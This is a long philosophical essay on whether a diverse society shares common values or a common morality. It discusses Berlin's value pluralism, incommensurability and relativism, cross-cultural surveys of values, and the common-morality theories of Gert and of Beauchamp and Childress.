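# Common Values and Common Morality in a Diverse Society

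## Values, moral rules and two meanings of pluralism

Neighbours often admire the same things, such as honesty, kindness and fairness. They may still blame one another for how they raise their children, treat their animals or look after their parents, and both sides can be sincere. A diverse society may have common values, meaning values that nearly everyone accepts. It may also have a common morality, meaning one system of moral rules that binds all its members and that they accept. Finding common values does not obviously settle whether there is a common morality. The two are easy to confuse when terms are used loosely, especially the term "pluralism".

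### Values, rules and moralities

A value is something a person treats as worth having, protecting or honouring, such as honesty, liberty or family loyalty. It does not by itself settle what anyone must do. A moral rule does, because it is a demand on conduct that people hold one another to, with blame for those who break it. An example is "Do not lie to a buyer about the brakes."

Suppose two sisters whose father has just died both want to honour him, and both care deeply about respect for the dead. The elder believes that respect forbids burning a body, while the younger believes that respect requires it. They can follow only one of these rules, and whichever sister loses will blame the other. A questionnaire about values would not detect their disagreement, because both would give the same answer.

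In *Descriptive relativism*, David Wong (1998) describes a similar pattern between societies, which may share fundamental values but differ in their moral beliefs because they have to apply those values under different conditions. He also gives the relativist's reply that this explains some disagreements but leaves many others unexplained, such as those over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. The reply seems right, because the example of the sisters shows only that one value can support incompatible rules, not that a shared value underlies every moral disagreement.

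A morality is a system of moral rules, including their exceptions, their priorities, and whom they bind and protect. Two people can both accept "do not lie" and still have different moralities if one of them excuses lies that spare feelings, or thinks the rule protects only his own people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* calls this use of the word descriptive when it refers to the code of conduct that a society, group or individual actually accepts, as in "the morality of the ancient Greeks". The word also has a normative sense, the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions. A morality in the descriptive sense can be bad, for example if it ranks loyalty to the group so high that nobody in the group objects to serious harm done to outsiders. Descriptive morality also differs from law, which has written rules, official interpreters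 and fixed penalties, and from religion, which always includes more than a guide to conduct.

In a small, uniform society, almost everyone accepts the society's code, so there is little doubt about what "its morality" refers to. In large societies, however, people belong to groups, often religious ones, whose codes conflict with that of the wider society, and members who side with their group will regard those who follow the wider code as acting immorally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether to describe such a case as two conflicting moralities, a conflict within one morality, or a religious code in conflict with morality. The society has no common morality under the first description but has a partly disputed one under the second.

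### Berlin's thesis

In philosophy, value pluralism is the thesis that there are several basic values that cannot be reduced to one and can conflict. Readers mostly associate it with Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), the British philosopher and historian of ideas who gave the lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* in 1958. His account contains "many ambiguities and even obscurities", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, and later philosophers have done much work to clarify it.

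In his last essay, *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, Berlin (1998) held that the values a person can pursue while remaining recognisably human are many but finite in number. He gave 74, 122 and 26 as arbitrary examples of what that number might be. He thought these values objective because pursuing them is part of what it is to be a human being. Someone who does not pursue a given value can still, with enough imagination, see why another person would. Berlin added that all human beings must have some values in common, but he meant this as a condition of people understanding one another, which falls far short of a set of rules.

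The opposite view is monism, according to which there is only one ultimate value. A utilitarian who thinks that value is pleasure will say that friendship and knowledge matter only so far as they contribute to pleasure. For Berlin, monism also included the old belief that all genuine truths fit together in a single harmony. He blamed monism for despotism, because those who claim to know the harmony will claim the right to command everyone else. This charge goes too far when applied to monism about value, since a person can think that pleasure is the only ultimate value and also that nobody knows enough about other people's pleasures to be trusted to command them.

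The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) points out that almost everyone accepts that many different things are valuable. Monists and pluralists disagree about whether there is one fundamental value or several. G. E. Moore was a monist in this sense, because he thought that many kinds of things are good but that they all have the same property of goodness in varying amounts. W. D. Ross was a pluralist, because he thought that there are several prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a weightier one overrides them) with nothing further in common. Listing many values therefore does not make someone a pluralist at this level, and Moore and Ross could have agreed on every item in a list of good things.

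One argument for pluralism starts from regret. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams observed that a person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret what she gave up. Suppose a woman turns down a post abroad to nurse her mother. If the two options offered only different amounts of a single value and she chose the larger, she seems to have nothing to regret. If they offered different values, her regret makes sense, because the option she chose lacked something the other offered. A monist can answer that she misses a particular source of the one value, as someone can miss one friend while enjoying another's company. That answer has some force, so regret supports pluralism but does not prove it.

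### Incommensurable values

Values are incommensurable when no common measure can rank them or trade one off against another. People often describe liberty and equality this way. Philosophers also apply the word to options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

The argument for that second definition shows why it isn't the contradiction it sounds like. Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, such as a little more pay, would make it better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem to. So the careers are not equal, and since neither is better, none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal)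 holds between them. Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, reject the conclusion. They compare "better than" with "bald", which has borderline cases that counting hairs can't settle. On their view, it may be indeterminate which of the three usual relations holds between law and music, but that does not mean that none of them holds. Chang accepts that the three relations fail and adds a fourth, "on a par". She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, meaning that neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, but they can still be meaningfully compared.

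A value pluralist needs to claim less than Berlin supposed. McKinnon (2003), in *Toleration and the Character of Pluralism*, separates two claims that the word "incommensurable" is used to make. One is that some values cannot be realised together in a single life or community, and the other is that it makes no sense to compare their worth. She adds that Berlin thought any comparison of values required a master value, and that Raz's account avoids this mistake. Two things might be comparable even if no third thing measures both. A pluralist can therefore hold that mercy and justice are both basic and still judge that mercy matters more in a particular case, but must give up a formula that would rank them in every case.

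### Pluralism and relativism

In its main philosophical form, relativism holds that moral judgments are never true or justified absolutely, but only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of "Polygamy is wrong", which might be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, describes the doctrine as the view that no single morality is true or most justified. A weaker claim, often also called relativism, is that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than the agreements. This descriptive relativism concerns what people believe, and it leaves open whether some of them are mistaken.

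Value pluralism answers a different question, how many basic values there are. Berlin was impatient with anyone who confused it with relativism. He did not think that preferring kindness to concentration camps was like preferring coffee with milk. He found Nazi values detestable and thought the Nazis were wrong about the facts, for instance in believing that some human beings are subhuman, but he also claimed to understand how misinformed people came to hold such values. Thomas Nagel, in *Pluralism and Coherence*, calls him a moral realist for this reason. Other pluralists also set limits. Weinstock (1998), in *Moral pluralism*, holds that rational constraints on what can count as a moral value separate pluralism from relativism.

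According to Yumatle (2015), in *Pluralism*, relativists see divisions between cultures, each with its own standards, while pluralists see divisions between values, which can conflict within a single culture or a single person. The woman who nursed her mother, for example, faced a conflict of values without encountering another culture.

Berlin and Yumatle both describe relativists a little unfairly. Berlin's relativist says "my values are mine, yours are yours" and concludes that neither side can claim to be right. Yumatle's relativist cannot make sense of a disagreement across cultures. But Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz and Wong all use moral disagreement to argue for relativism, so they must think it intelligible, and many relativists accept that people may judge others by their own standards. Pluralism and relativism are also compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that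 pluralism is independent of any particular theory of moral truth, so a person could believe that there are several basic values and also that claims about them are true only relative to a group.

### A thesis about value and a fact about people

Outside philosophy, "pluralism" usually means that people in a society hold different values and moral views. A journalist who calls Canada a pluralist society is saying that Canadians differ in this way, and is not taking a position on whether all values reduce to one. "Moral diversity" is a clearer name for this fact.

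The political philosopher Charles Larmore draws a closely related distinction, most directly in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement* (1994). For Larmore, pluralism is the conviction that the human good takes many forms, with no single basis such as pleasure or knowledge. Young (2002), in *Illusions of Difference?*, quotes his remark that pluralism concerns "agreement about the independent and equal value of different ideals". In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism* (1999), by contrast, Larmore describes reasonable disagreement among people who converse in good faith, apply the general capacities of reason as best they can, and find that on the nature of a good life "the more we talk, the more we disagree". Reasonable disagreement is narrower than moral diversity, which also includes differences that come from ignorance, haste or self-interest.

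Value pluralism and moral diversity can each exist without the other. The people of an imaginary island might all regard kinship, piety and freedom as separate goods, put kinship first when these conflict, and regret what they lose by doing so. Value pluralism may be true there, and the islanders even believe it, but they have hardly any moral diversity. During Europe's wars of religion, Catholics and Protestants disagreed bitterly about how to live. By Berlin's account, though, both sides assumed that there was only one truth, and neither credited the other with sincerity. Moral diversity was widespread even though almost nobody believed in pluralism. Such disagreement doesn't require pluralism to be true, either. If pleasure were the only ultimate value, people would still disagree about what brings it, and some would still deny that it is the only one.

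So neither value pluralism nor reasonable disagreement entails the other, but value pluralism may help explain reasonable disagreement. If there are several basic values and no formula for ranking them, people with different lives will probably rank them differently, and careful reasoning will not always resolve their differences. Kyle Johannsen, in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy* (2021), notes that Larmore tentatively concedes this explanatory role to value pluralism. George Crowder, who defends liberalism on pluralist grounds, goes further and claims at one point that value pluralism implies reasonable disagreement. The island is a counterexample to Crowder's claim if implication is meant strictly, but the claim is much more plausible as a prediction about what would happen to the islanders after a century of free argument and immigration.

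The distinction affects the argument for toleration. Berlin thought that toleration follows if pluralism is valid. Larmore objects that reasonable people disagree about pluralism itself, so a state that bases its principles on it takes sides in the dispute it meant to settle. Berlin's argument gives a devout believer who thinks there is one highest good no reason to be tolerant. Larmore's objection seems sound, but his own starting point is also controversial, since the same believer may doubt that those who reject the highest good are reasoning well.

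The political philosopher John Rawls contributed to the confusion between the two meanings of pluralism by using the phrase "the fact of reasonable pluralism" for disagreement among reasonable people. Larmore calls this use of "pluralism" misleading, but grants that Rawls did not confuse the two ideas himself.

### What it means to share something

The word "share" is also ambiguous. Suppose every household on a street thinks people should keep quiet after ten at night. They might share this view in three senses.

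In the weakest sense, each household happens to accept it. Nobody has mentioned it, and each may suspect that the others would laugh at it. A survey of such a street could find unanimous agreement that no resident knew about.

Then somebody brings up noise at a meeting, and the households learn that they all hold the same view. Residents can now predict one another's behaviour and appeal to the view in conversation, but they may still treat quiet as a private preference or a personal ideal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who adopts a very demanding code for himself and thinks less well of those who do not, without judging them immoral. Every household on the street could likewise take pride in its own quiet without complaining about a neighbour's party.

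In the strongest sense of sharing a rule, the residents hold one another to it. They knock on the door at eleven and expect an apology, and the person who opens the door usually thinks one is due. Only in this sense do they share a moral rule. Enforcement alone does not guarantee the weaker kinds of sharing, since residents might enforce a rule that half of them privately dislike, while each of those who dislike it assumes that the rest believe in it.

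Larmore relies on a similar difference in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, where he argues that the principles of a liberal state are more than whatever common ground exists among people who otherwise disagree. They depend on a more basic commitment to look for principles that reasonable people can accept, and he finds in that commitment a principle of respect for persons. Common ground might be accidental and might shrink over time, but even then citizens can demand that one another keep looking for terms that others can accept.

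## Common values and the evidence that people share them

In the early 1990s, as the Cold War ended and ethnic war broke out in the former Yugoslavia, several philosophers and religious leaders tried to identify what people of different nations and faiths have in common. They mostly looked for values rather than a complete system of moral rules, and they kept their lists short.

### What common values are for

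In *Common values*, the philosopher Sissela Bok (1995) asks which moral values people could share across national, ethnic and religious boundaries. Her answer, which she calls minimalist, consists of duties of mutual support and loyalty, limits on violence, deceit and betrayal, and simple procedures for settling disputes justly. Bok thinks that even the simplest communities had to work these out to survive. A village where people could not trust their neighbours' word or sleep safely would soon break up, whatever their religious beliefs.

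Bok's list is short because survival requires so little. A short list is also easier to accept, since each added item, such as monogamy or free speech, would give somebody a reason to reject the list. Bok does not think people could live well by the minimum alone, and she expects them to draw fuller ideals from their own traditions. Her limits on violence and deceit are close to the kind of moral rules from which the philosopher Bernard Gert built a whole system, but Bok mainly wants a starting point for dialogue, negotiation and cooperation. She denies that people have to choose between common values and respect for cultural diversity.

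Bok had already applied a similar list to governments. According to *Pursuing Peace*, a 1989 review in The Christian Science Monitor, she took four standards for foreign policy from Immanuel Kant's essay "Perpetual Peace", which were to renounce violence, tell the truth, keep commitments and strictly limit secrecy. Two governments could accept all four while disagreeing completely about religion or economics.

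In a lecture in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, the philosopher Stuart Hampshire argued that views about just distribution and just punishment will always vary with people's conceptions of the good, but that most cultures, in most times and places, value fair procedures for resolving conflicts. Conflicts arise everywhere, and without a procedure the stronger side wins.

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, uses a protest to illustrate the values that people in different societies share. *Thick and Thin* (1994) opens with television pictures of a 1989 march in Prague, where people carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer understood the signs at once. By "justice" the marchers meant an end to arbitrary arrests, equal enforcement of the law and no more privileges for party officials. Walzer calls this a thin meaning. The thick meaning of "justice" includes everything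 that a society's history and institutions have taught its members about who deserves what.

Walzer's thin morality consists of "some reiterated features of particular thick or maximal moralities", as quoted in Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, and he thinks that nobody has it by itself. People learn a thick morality first, and notice the overlap with other people's when tyranny or brutality makes it important. The overlap is enough for outsiders to understand a protest, join it and condemn the regime. In *Moral Minimalism in the Political Realm*, Virvidakis compares Walzer's thin vocabulary to a "moral Esperanto" that lets people from different cultures communicate at a basic level and criticise their own practices. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because Esperanto is a separate language that somebody designed. Walzer denies that anyone can build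 a full universal ethics on the overlap, and he does not accept shared rules of discussion as a neutral substitute, because he thinks they are not universal either.

Religious leaders attempted something more ambitious at the Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago in 1993, where many of them signed a Declaration Toward a Global Ethic, drafted by the Swiss theologian Hans Küng. They agreed that every human being must be treated humanely, and committed themselves to non-violence and respect for life, a just economic order, tolerance and truthfulness, and equal rights and partnership between men and women. They hoped this would help religions cooperate and make a more peaceful world order possible, and they denied that they were founding a single world religion or replacing the ethics of any existing one. Bok discusses the gathering in her book, but the declaration's list is much less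 minimal than hers, since it includes equal rights for women, which communities have survived for centuries without. The signatures also show only what the leaders would endorse, and many of their followers may never have heard of the document.

Some defenders of common values want them chiefly as a basis for criticising other cultures. *Basic Moral Values* (1995), an article in *Ethics & International Affairs*, argues for example that cultures share a core of objective values and build different secondary values on it. Without an objective core, it argues, objections to Hitler or Idi Amin would be only a matter of taste. But agreement is weaker evidence of objectivity than this argument requires, since nearly everyone could be wrong about the same thing. A person may also have good reasons to object to slavery in a society where everyone accepts it, so criticism does not depend on agreement.

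### What people rate, praise and condemn

Walzer's account depends on the factual claim that people elsewhere understood the signs in Prague as he did. A critical essay, *the dangers of walzer*, objects that he speaks for all people everywhere. The objection is fair, because one viewer's reaction to the television news is not evidence of how anyone else reacted. Social scientists have collected much better evidence from questionnaires and anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies.

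In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, the psychologists Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a questionnaire that lists 56 or 57 values, such as honesty, wealth and pleasure. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi grouped the values into ten types and compared average ratings in three sets of samples: fairly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54.

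Benevolence, which includes helpfulness, honesty and loyalty, came first in all three sets. Self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, and universalism, which includes equality and social justice, came next. Power came last. Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each nation's ten averages with the averages for the rest of its set. The mean correlation was about 0.9 in each set, where 1 would mean that the two series rise and fall exactly in step and 0 would mean no linear relation. They offer an explanation similar to Bok's, that groups need their members to cooperate to survive, so parents and teachers everywhere encourage the values that support cooperation.

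The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa, where people in every black African sample of teachers or students rated conformity above all other types of value and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. The mean correlation for African students was 0.73. Some of these samples produced unreliable data, perhaps because rating abstract words on a numerical scale is an unfamiliar task, but that cannot be the whole explanation. African students' rankings correlated at 0.94 with those of other African nations, so they seem to have a different order of priorities rather than the usual order measured inaccurately.

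*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. The study used anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies, chosen to represent humanity as well as possible, rather than questionnaires in which people report on themselves.

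From 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, the researchers extracted 962 observations in which a society treated one of these behaviours as morally good or bad. The behaviour was considered good in all but one. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Curry and colleagues treat this as a case in which one cooperative value (a display of dominance) outweighed another (respect for property). This reading is plausible, but if researchers can redescribe any counterexample this way, it is hard to say what would refute the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised a similar worry in a comment published with the article.

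Although the result was nearly unanimous, the researchers found an average of only 4.4 of the seven values in each of the 60 societies. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies and helping family in 47, but fairness in only nine. A value may be missing just because no anthropologist wrote it down, and societies with more material in the archive did show more of the seven. The study found no societies that condemn these behaviours, which is substantial because philosophers from John Locke to Jesse Prinz have supposed that almost any moral principle is rejected somewhere.

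The study does not support Curry's statement to the World Economic Forum (2019) that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." A code includes priorities and exceptions, and the researchers could record only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or what they did when two values conflicted. Their impression was that societies differed in whether family came before the group, and that some demanded revenge where others put solidarity first.

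A larger follow-up adds less evidence than its size suggests. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to count words associated with each of the seven values in descriptions of 256 societies, including 196 new ones. They again found most of the values in most societies. But when they checked the computer's results against the earlier human coding, it had correctly flagged 110 paragraphs about family values and wrongly flagged 469. Across the original 60 societies, it detected fairness in 58%, while the human coders had found it in 15%. Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably overcounts to the same extent in the new societies, so the true frequencies are similar in both groups. That may be right, but it is an inference, and Curry worked on both studies.

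Their spot-checks are more informative than the totals. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung San of southern Africa do not value fighting and have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Another described Greek villagers who drew lots because they thought nobody, not even a brother, could be impartial when his own interests were involved. The villagers trusted a fair procedure more than they trusted people to be fair, as Hampshire would have expected.

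The World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, provides evidence of growing disagreement. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries up to 2022. They put the answers to each of 40 questions on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages were spread in each round of the survey. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions.

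The divergence grew most for questions about personal freedom and obedience. Differences between countries over whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%, and over euthanasia by 61%. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Much of the divergence came from rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries tended to become more alike. Changes in which countries took part do not explain the result, because Jackson and Medvedev found more divergence in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s even among the 33 countries that took part in all three decades. But the pace has slowed, and they found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s.

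### How agreement and divergence can both be real

Jackson and Medvedev's findings are consistent with those of the other researchers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people in two countries give kindness an average rating of 5, freedom 4 and obedience 3. Thirty years later, the first country's averages are unchanged and the second's are 6, 4 and 2. Both countries still rank the three values in the same order, and the correlation between their ratings is still exactly 1, because the second country's ratings have only spread out evenly. An anthropologist would record approval of all three values in both places. But the two countries, which used to give obedience the same rating, now differ on it by a point.

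Real data show the same pattern. The teachers and students in Schwartz and Bardi's study had almost the same ranking of ten types of value, with a correlation of 0.93, but their average ratings differed significantly on eight of the ten. For example, teachers cared more about tradition and security, and students cared more about pleasure and achievement.

The researchers also asked about different things. Schwartz and Bardi's respondents rated values, whereas six of the seven World Values Survey questions on which answers diverged most were about whether conduct such as divorce or abortion is ever justifiable. Someone who answers that divorce is never justifiable has stated something much closer to a moral rule, and people with the same values can disagree about rules, as the two sisters did over their father's funeral.

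National averages also hide disagreement within a country. If half a country rates obedience at 6 and the other half at 0, the average is the same as if everyone had chosen 3. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries with more internal disagreement, such as India and South Africa, tend to look more typical of the world as a whole. They found no general trend in disagreement within countries. Their evidence that Australia and Pakistan have diverged therefore does not show that Australians of different backgrounds have. Residents of a mixed city may also disagree with one another despite the similar national averages that Schwartz and Bardi found.

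### Whether a short list is empty

A sceptic may say that people agree about justice and honesty only because such words commit them to so little. The research partly supports this objection, because some of its categories are broad, and a broader category is easier to find everywhere but offers less guidance on what to do. Curry and colleagues counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises as forms of reciprocity, so a society that demanded revenge and one that demanded forgiveness would both count as approving of reciprocity. Their description of respect for property includes not stealing "from your group at least", which leaves open what people may do to outsiders. Fairness was rare partly because they defined it strictly, as dividing something in order to settle or prevent a dispute. An independent coder who also counted ordinary sharing found fairness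 in 148 more paragraphs.

Bok can reply that a short list still rules things out. A government that tortures prisoners violates the limit on violence, and it cannot excuse itself by appealing to its national culture, because that culture needed the same limit to survive. She can also point out that she offered the list as a starting point for negotiation, and that negotiators who accept limits on deceit have something to work with even if they agree on little else. The first reply is weaker, because a community needs to limit violence among its own members but can survive while treating prisoners or foreigners brutally, as many have.

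Walzer answers that thin words have specific meaning for the people who use them. The marchers in Prague had particular arrests and officials in mind, and people who had never been to Czechoslovakia could recognise the grievance because such treatment was also wrong in their own thick moralities. He adds that a thin morality can be intense. People will risk prison to protest arbitrary arrest even if they would do nothing to support a theory of how goods should be distributed.

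This answer works well for flagrant wrongs, and Walzer does not claim that it goes much further. After the regime fell, Czechs and Slovaks had to decide what to do about houses that the state had confiscated decades earlier. The family who had lost a house and the family who had since lived in it for thirty years could both have marched behind the sign that read "Justice" and still disagreed about who should have the house.

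## Common morality as one system of rules

The American philosopher Bernard Gert held that people already share a whole morality rather than a few thin values, including a procedure for deciding when someone may break its rules. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Gert argued that philosophers miss this because they concentrate on controversies such as abortion and the treatment of animals, which make up a very small part of moral life. Most moral matters are so uncontroversial that nobody consciously decides anything about them. For example, two Czech families who both claim the same house agree that neither may poison the other, forge a deed or bribe the judge, but they would not think to count these as points of agreement.

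Gert (1989), in *Morality versus Slogans*, compares morality to grammar, a system of rules that every speaker follows but few can describe. He adds that people hold even teenagers responsible for what they do, so morality must be simple enough for teenagers to understand. That argument shows what a fair system would be like, but it does not prove that people have one, since they might blame one another unfairly.

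### Gert's ten rules

Gert starts from five harms: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. He claims that all rational people avoid these unless they have a good enough reason not to. A patient with bone cancer, for example, has such a reason when she lets a surgeon amputate her arm. People may rank the harms differently. One patient would rather die than live in permanent agony and another would rather live, but both regard death and agony as bad.

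Five of Gert's ten moral rules forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving someone of freedom or pleasure, all of which cause harm directly. The other five forbid deceiving, breaking promises, cheating, breaking the law, and neglecting one's duty. Breaking one of these second five rules does not always hurt anyone, but people would suffer if everyone did it. Gert uses "duty" to mean what a job or role requires, such as a teacher turning up for class.

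Gert's system also contains moral ideals, which encourage people to prevent or relieve the same harms. A person can obey all ten rules towards everyone at once, but nobody can relieve everyone's pain. Gert therefore concludes that a society may punish people who break the rules without justification but not people who merely fail to pursue the ideals. An ideal can still outweigh a rule, so anyone may break a promise to meet a friend at the cinema if that is necessary to save a life.

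### Testing a violation

All ten rules have exceptions, and Gert's test for them has two steps. The first is to describe the violation by answering ten questions: which rule it breaks; which harms it causes, avoids or prevents; what the person harmed believes and wants; whether either party has a special duty to the other; what goods it produces; whether it prevents another violation; whether it punishes one; whether there is a better alternative; whether it is intentional or only done knowingly; and whether the situation is an emergency. The second is to compare what would happen if everyone knew that violations fitting this description were allowed with what would happen if everyone knew they were not.

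Gert thinks that a doctor may withhold a diagnosis, or even lie about it, when the patient is at serious risk of suicide. Suppose a severely depressed woman asks for her scan results, which show an incurable cancer. Her doctor believes that she will kill herself that night if she hears them, so he tells her that they have not arrived. He has broken the rule against deceiving and neglected his duty to inform her. She wants the truth, and the lie takes away her freedom to plan her remaining months, at least for a while, but it may prevent her death. He lies intentionally, in an emergency, and the lie neither prevents nor punishes anyone else's wrongdoing. Whether he has an alternative could decide the case, because he should tell her if he can do so with a psychiatrist present and a hospital bed ready.

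If he has no such alternative, he moves to the second step. If everyone knew that doctors may lie briefly to patients who would otherwise probably kill themselves, only a few severely depressed people would have reason to doubt what they hear. If everyone knew that doctors may never do so, some patients who might have lived would die. A rational person could well prefer to allow the lie. But if the woman would only be very upset, the doctor has to tell her. Almost everyone with cancer would be very upset, and if they all knew that doctors may lie to them, none of them could rely on good news.

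The doctor cannot defend his lie by saying that nobody will find out. Arras (2009) points out in *The hedgehog and the Borg* that some consequentialist theories could approve of a lie on that condition, whereas Gert accepts a violation only if one would be willing to allow it publicly. Gert's test resembles Immanuel Kant's, which asks whether a person could will that everyone act on the same maxim. Gert objects that "Never be the last to leave a party" fails Kant's test, because somebody has to be last, although there is nothing immoral about leaving early. His own test does not apply to this maxim, since leaving early breaks none of the ten rules.

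Arras doubts that people everywhere decide in this way, and complains that Gert claims to describe how people think but offers no anthropological evidence. The complaint is fair, because a grammarian checks proposed rules against what speakers say, while Gert mostly relied on his own sense of what everyone thinks. Curry and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing evidence, but only about which kinds of behaviour societies approve of, not about how people justify exceptions.

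### The disagreements Gert allows

Gert thinks most moral disagreements are really about facts. He reports that every moral disagreement he saw in seven years on a hospital's ethics committee depended on a disagreement about the facts. This is weak evidence about a diverse society, because people who work in the same hospital are likely to have similar training and follow the same laws.

Gert accepts that informed, impartial and rational people will sometimes disagree. *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory* (Gert, 2011) gives four reasons, the most familiar of which is that people rank harms differently. For example, a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour instead of 130 takes a small freedom from millions of drivers and probably prevents some deaths, and Gert sees no uniquely correct way to rank the loss of freedom against the deaths.

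People also disagree about whom the rules protect. Gert believes everyone agrees that they protect all moral agents, meaning those who are responsible for their own actions, but that not everyone agrees that they protect foetuses or animals. Other disagreements come from different views of human nature. For example, optimists and pessimists can disagree about whether someone may lie to spare a friend's feelings, because the answer depends on whether the general loss of trust would do more harm than the hurt feelings. Finally, people interpret the rules differently. If dyeing one's hair counts as deception, then "I felt like it" does not justify it. A more serious disagreement is whether a doctor who disconnects a ventilator at the patient's request is killing the patient.

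Morality has no authority to settle such cases, so Gert leaves the important ones to law and politics. People can fairly choose between morally acceptable answers by voting, but a vote cannot make an answer acceptable, since a majority could vote to take away a minority's freedom without justification.

### Beauchamp and Childress on universal norms

The American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress give common morality a smaller role. Their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* teaches clinicians to reason from four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not doing harm), beneficence and justice. According to Arras, early editions based these principles on philosophical theory, but the third edition (1989) based them on common morality. Beauchamp and Childress define common morality as the set of universal norms shared by all persons committed to morality. It includes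 rules such as telling the truth and keeping promises, and virtues such as honesty and kindness.

They distinguish this common morality from the particular moralities of cultures, religions and professions, which contain more detailed norms. The universal norms are too abstract to settle many cases, so people have to specify them by stating when, how, by whom and to whom they should be applied. For example, a nurse can't work out from "respect autonomy" alone whether to give antibiotics to a man with dementia who refused them in a document he signed years ago. A hospital might specify the principle as "follow a written refusal that the patient signed while competent". People also have to balance norms that conflict. When a dying patient asks a doctor for help to end her life, respect for her choice may conflict with respect for life and with fears about where a permissive policy would lead.

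Beauchamp and Childress then look for coherence among all these judgments, revising some to fit others. They do not think coherence is enough, because the pirates of the 1640s had a coherent creed about how to share their plunder. They therefore tie every particular morality to the universal norms.

Arras objects that the tie often fails to settle disagreements. Supporters of euthanasia can specify "do not kill" with an exception for competent, dying patients who are in great pain and ask for death. Opponents can refuse the exception by arguing that it would do more harm than good. Both positions come from the same norm. Beauchamp and Childress accept that this happens, so the objection mainly identifies a limit of their theory, which can exclude the pirates without settling the euthanasia debate.

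The two accounts also disagree about what the common morality contains. Beauchamp and Childress include a duty to rescue people in danger. Gert treats rescue as an ideal, except when someone in a nearly unique position can prevent a very serious harm with almost no sacrifice. Arras replies that a duty to prevent great harm at a reasonable sacrifice could bind everyone impartially, and that people living on a dollar a day might rank such a duty above the freedom of the affluent. In a review of Gert's book *Common Morality*, Stratton-Lake (2005) appeals to the strong intuition that it is wrong to refuse help that would require little or no sacrifice. This dispute makes it doubtful that people share a rule about how much they owe to strangers. It does not show that there is no common morality, since linguists can disagree about the grammar of a language that everyone around them speaks.

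### Sharing a morality without a theory

People who share moral rules may disagree about why the rules are binding. The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams believes that an act is wrong because it is contrary to the commands of a loving God, and he knows that many of his fellow citizens reject this. In *Religious Ethics in a Pluralistic Society*, he argues that such disagreement does not threaten common morality. Children learn that it is wrong to take other people's things long before they hear any theory of why, and most people reach adulthood knowing little ethical theory.

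Adams argues that common morality can survive even when people discover how deeply theorists disagree, because almost everyone is more confident that lying and killing are generally wrong than that any theory is right, and would reject a theory that implied otherwise. He compares this with physics. People knew that a pint of mercury is heavier than a pint of water long before quantum mechanics, and they will still know it if physicists replace quantum mechanics. An atheist and a believer in a philosophy department can likewise agree on how to treat a struggling student fairly.

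Adams's common morality is looser than Gert's. He calls it an "untheoretical jumble of agreements" and says its size depends on who is included. It covers more within North America than across the world, and more still among the people someone usually meets. It resembles the minimal social morality that the philosopher P. F. Strawson described, and covers much less than the judge Patrick Devlin thought a society needs to survive. For Adams, whether a common morality exists is also a matter of degree, whereas Gert thinks everyone has the same one.

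### Who counts as committed to morality

Beauchamp and Childress say that everyone committed to morality accepts the universal norms. *When the universal is particular* (Bach, 2021) describes Beauchamp's response to the example of a Taliban fighter willing to die for the destruction of America. Beauchamp said that the fighter is devoted to a supreme value but not morally committed, because he does not accept the common morality or promote human flourishing. If rejecting the norms is enough to make someone not morally committed, there can be no counterexamples, and the norms are universal only by definition.

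Beauchamp and Childress reply that their claim is empirical and that a survey of morally committed people would confirm it. Bach points out that after decades nobody has done such a survey. A survey could be informative if researchers chose participants without using the norms they wanted to test. For example, they could select people who think it wrong to harm others and then ask them about truthfulness, promises and rescue. But this would still leave out people who reject the norm against harm, and the bioethicist Leigh Turner, whom Bach cites, observes that some communities prize war.

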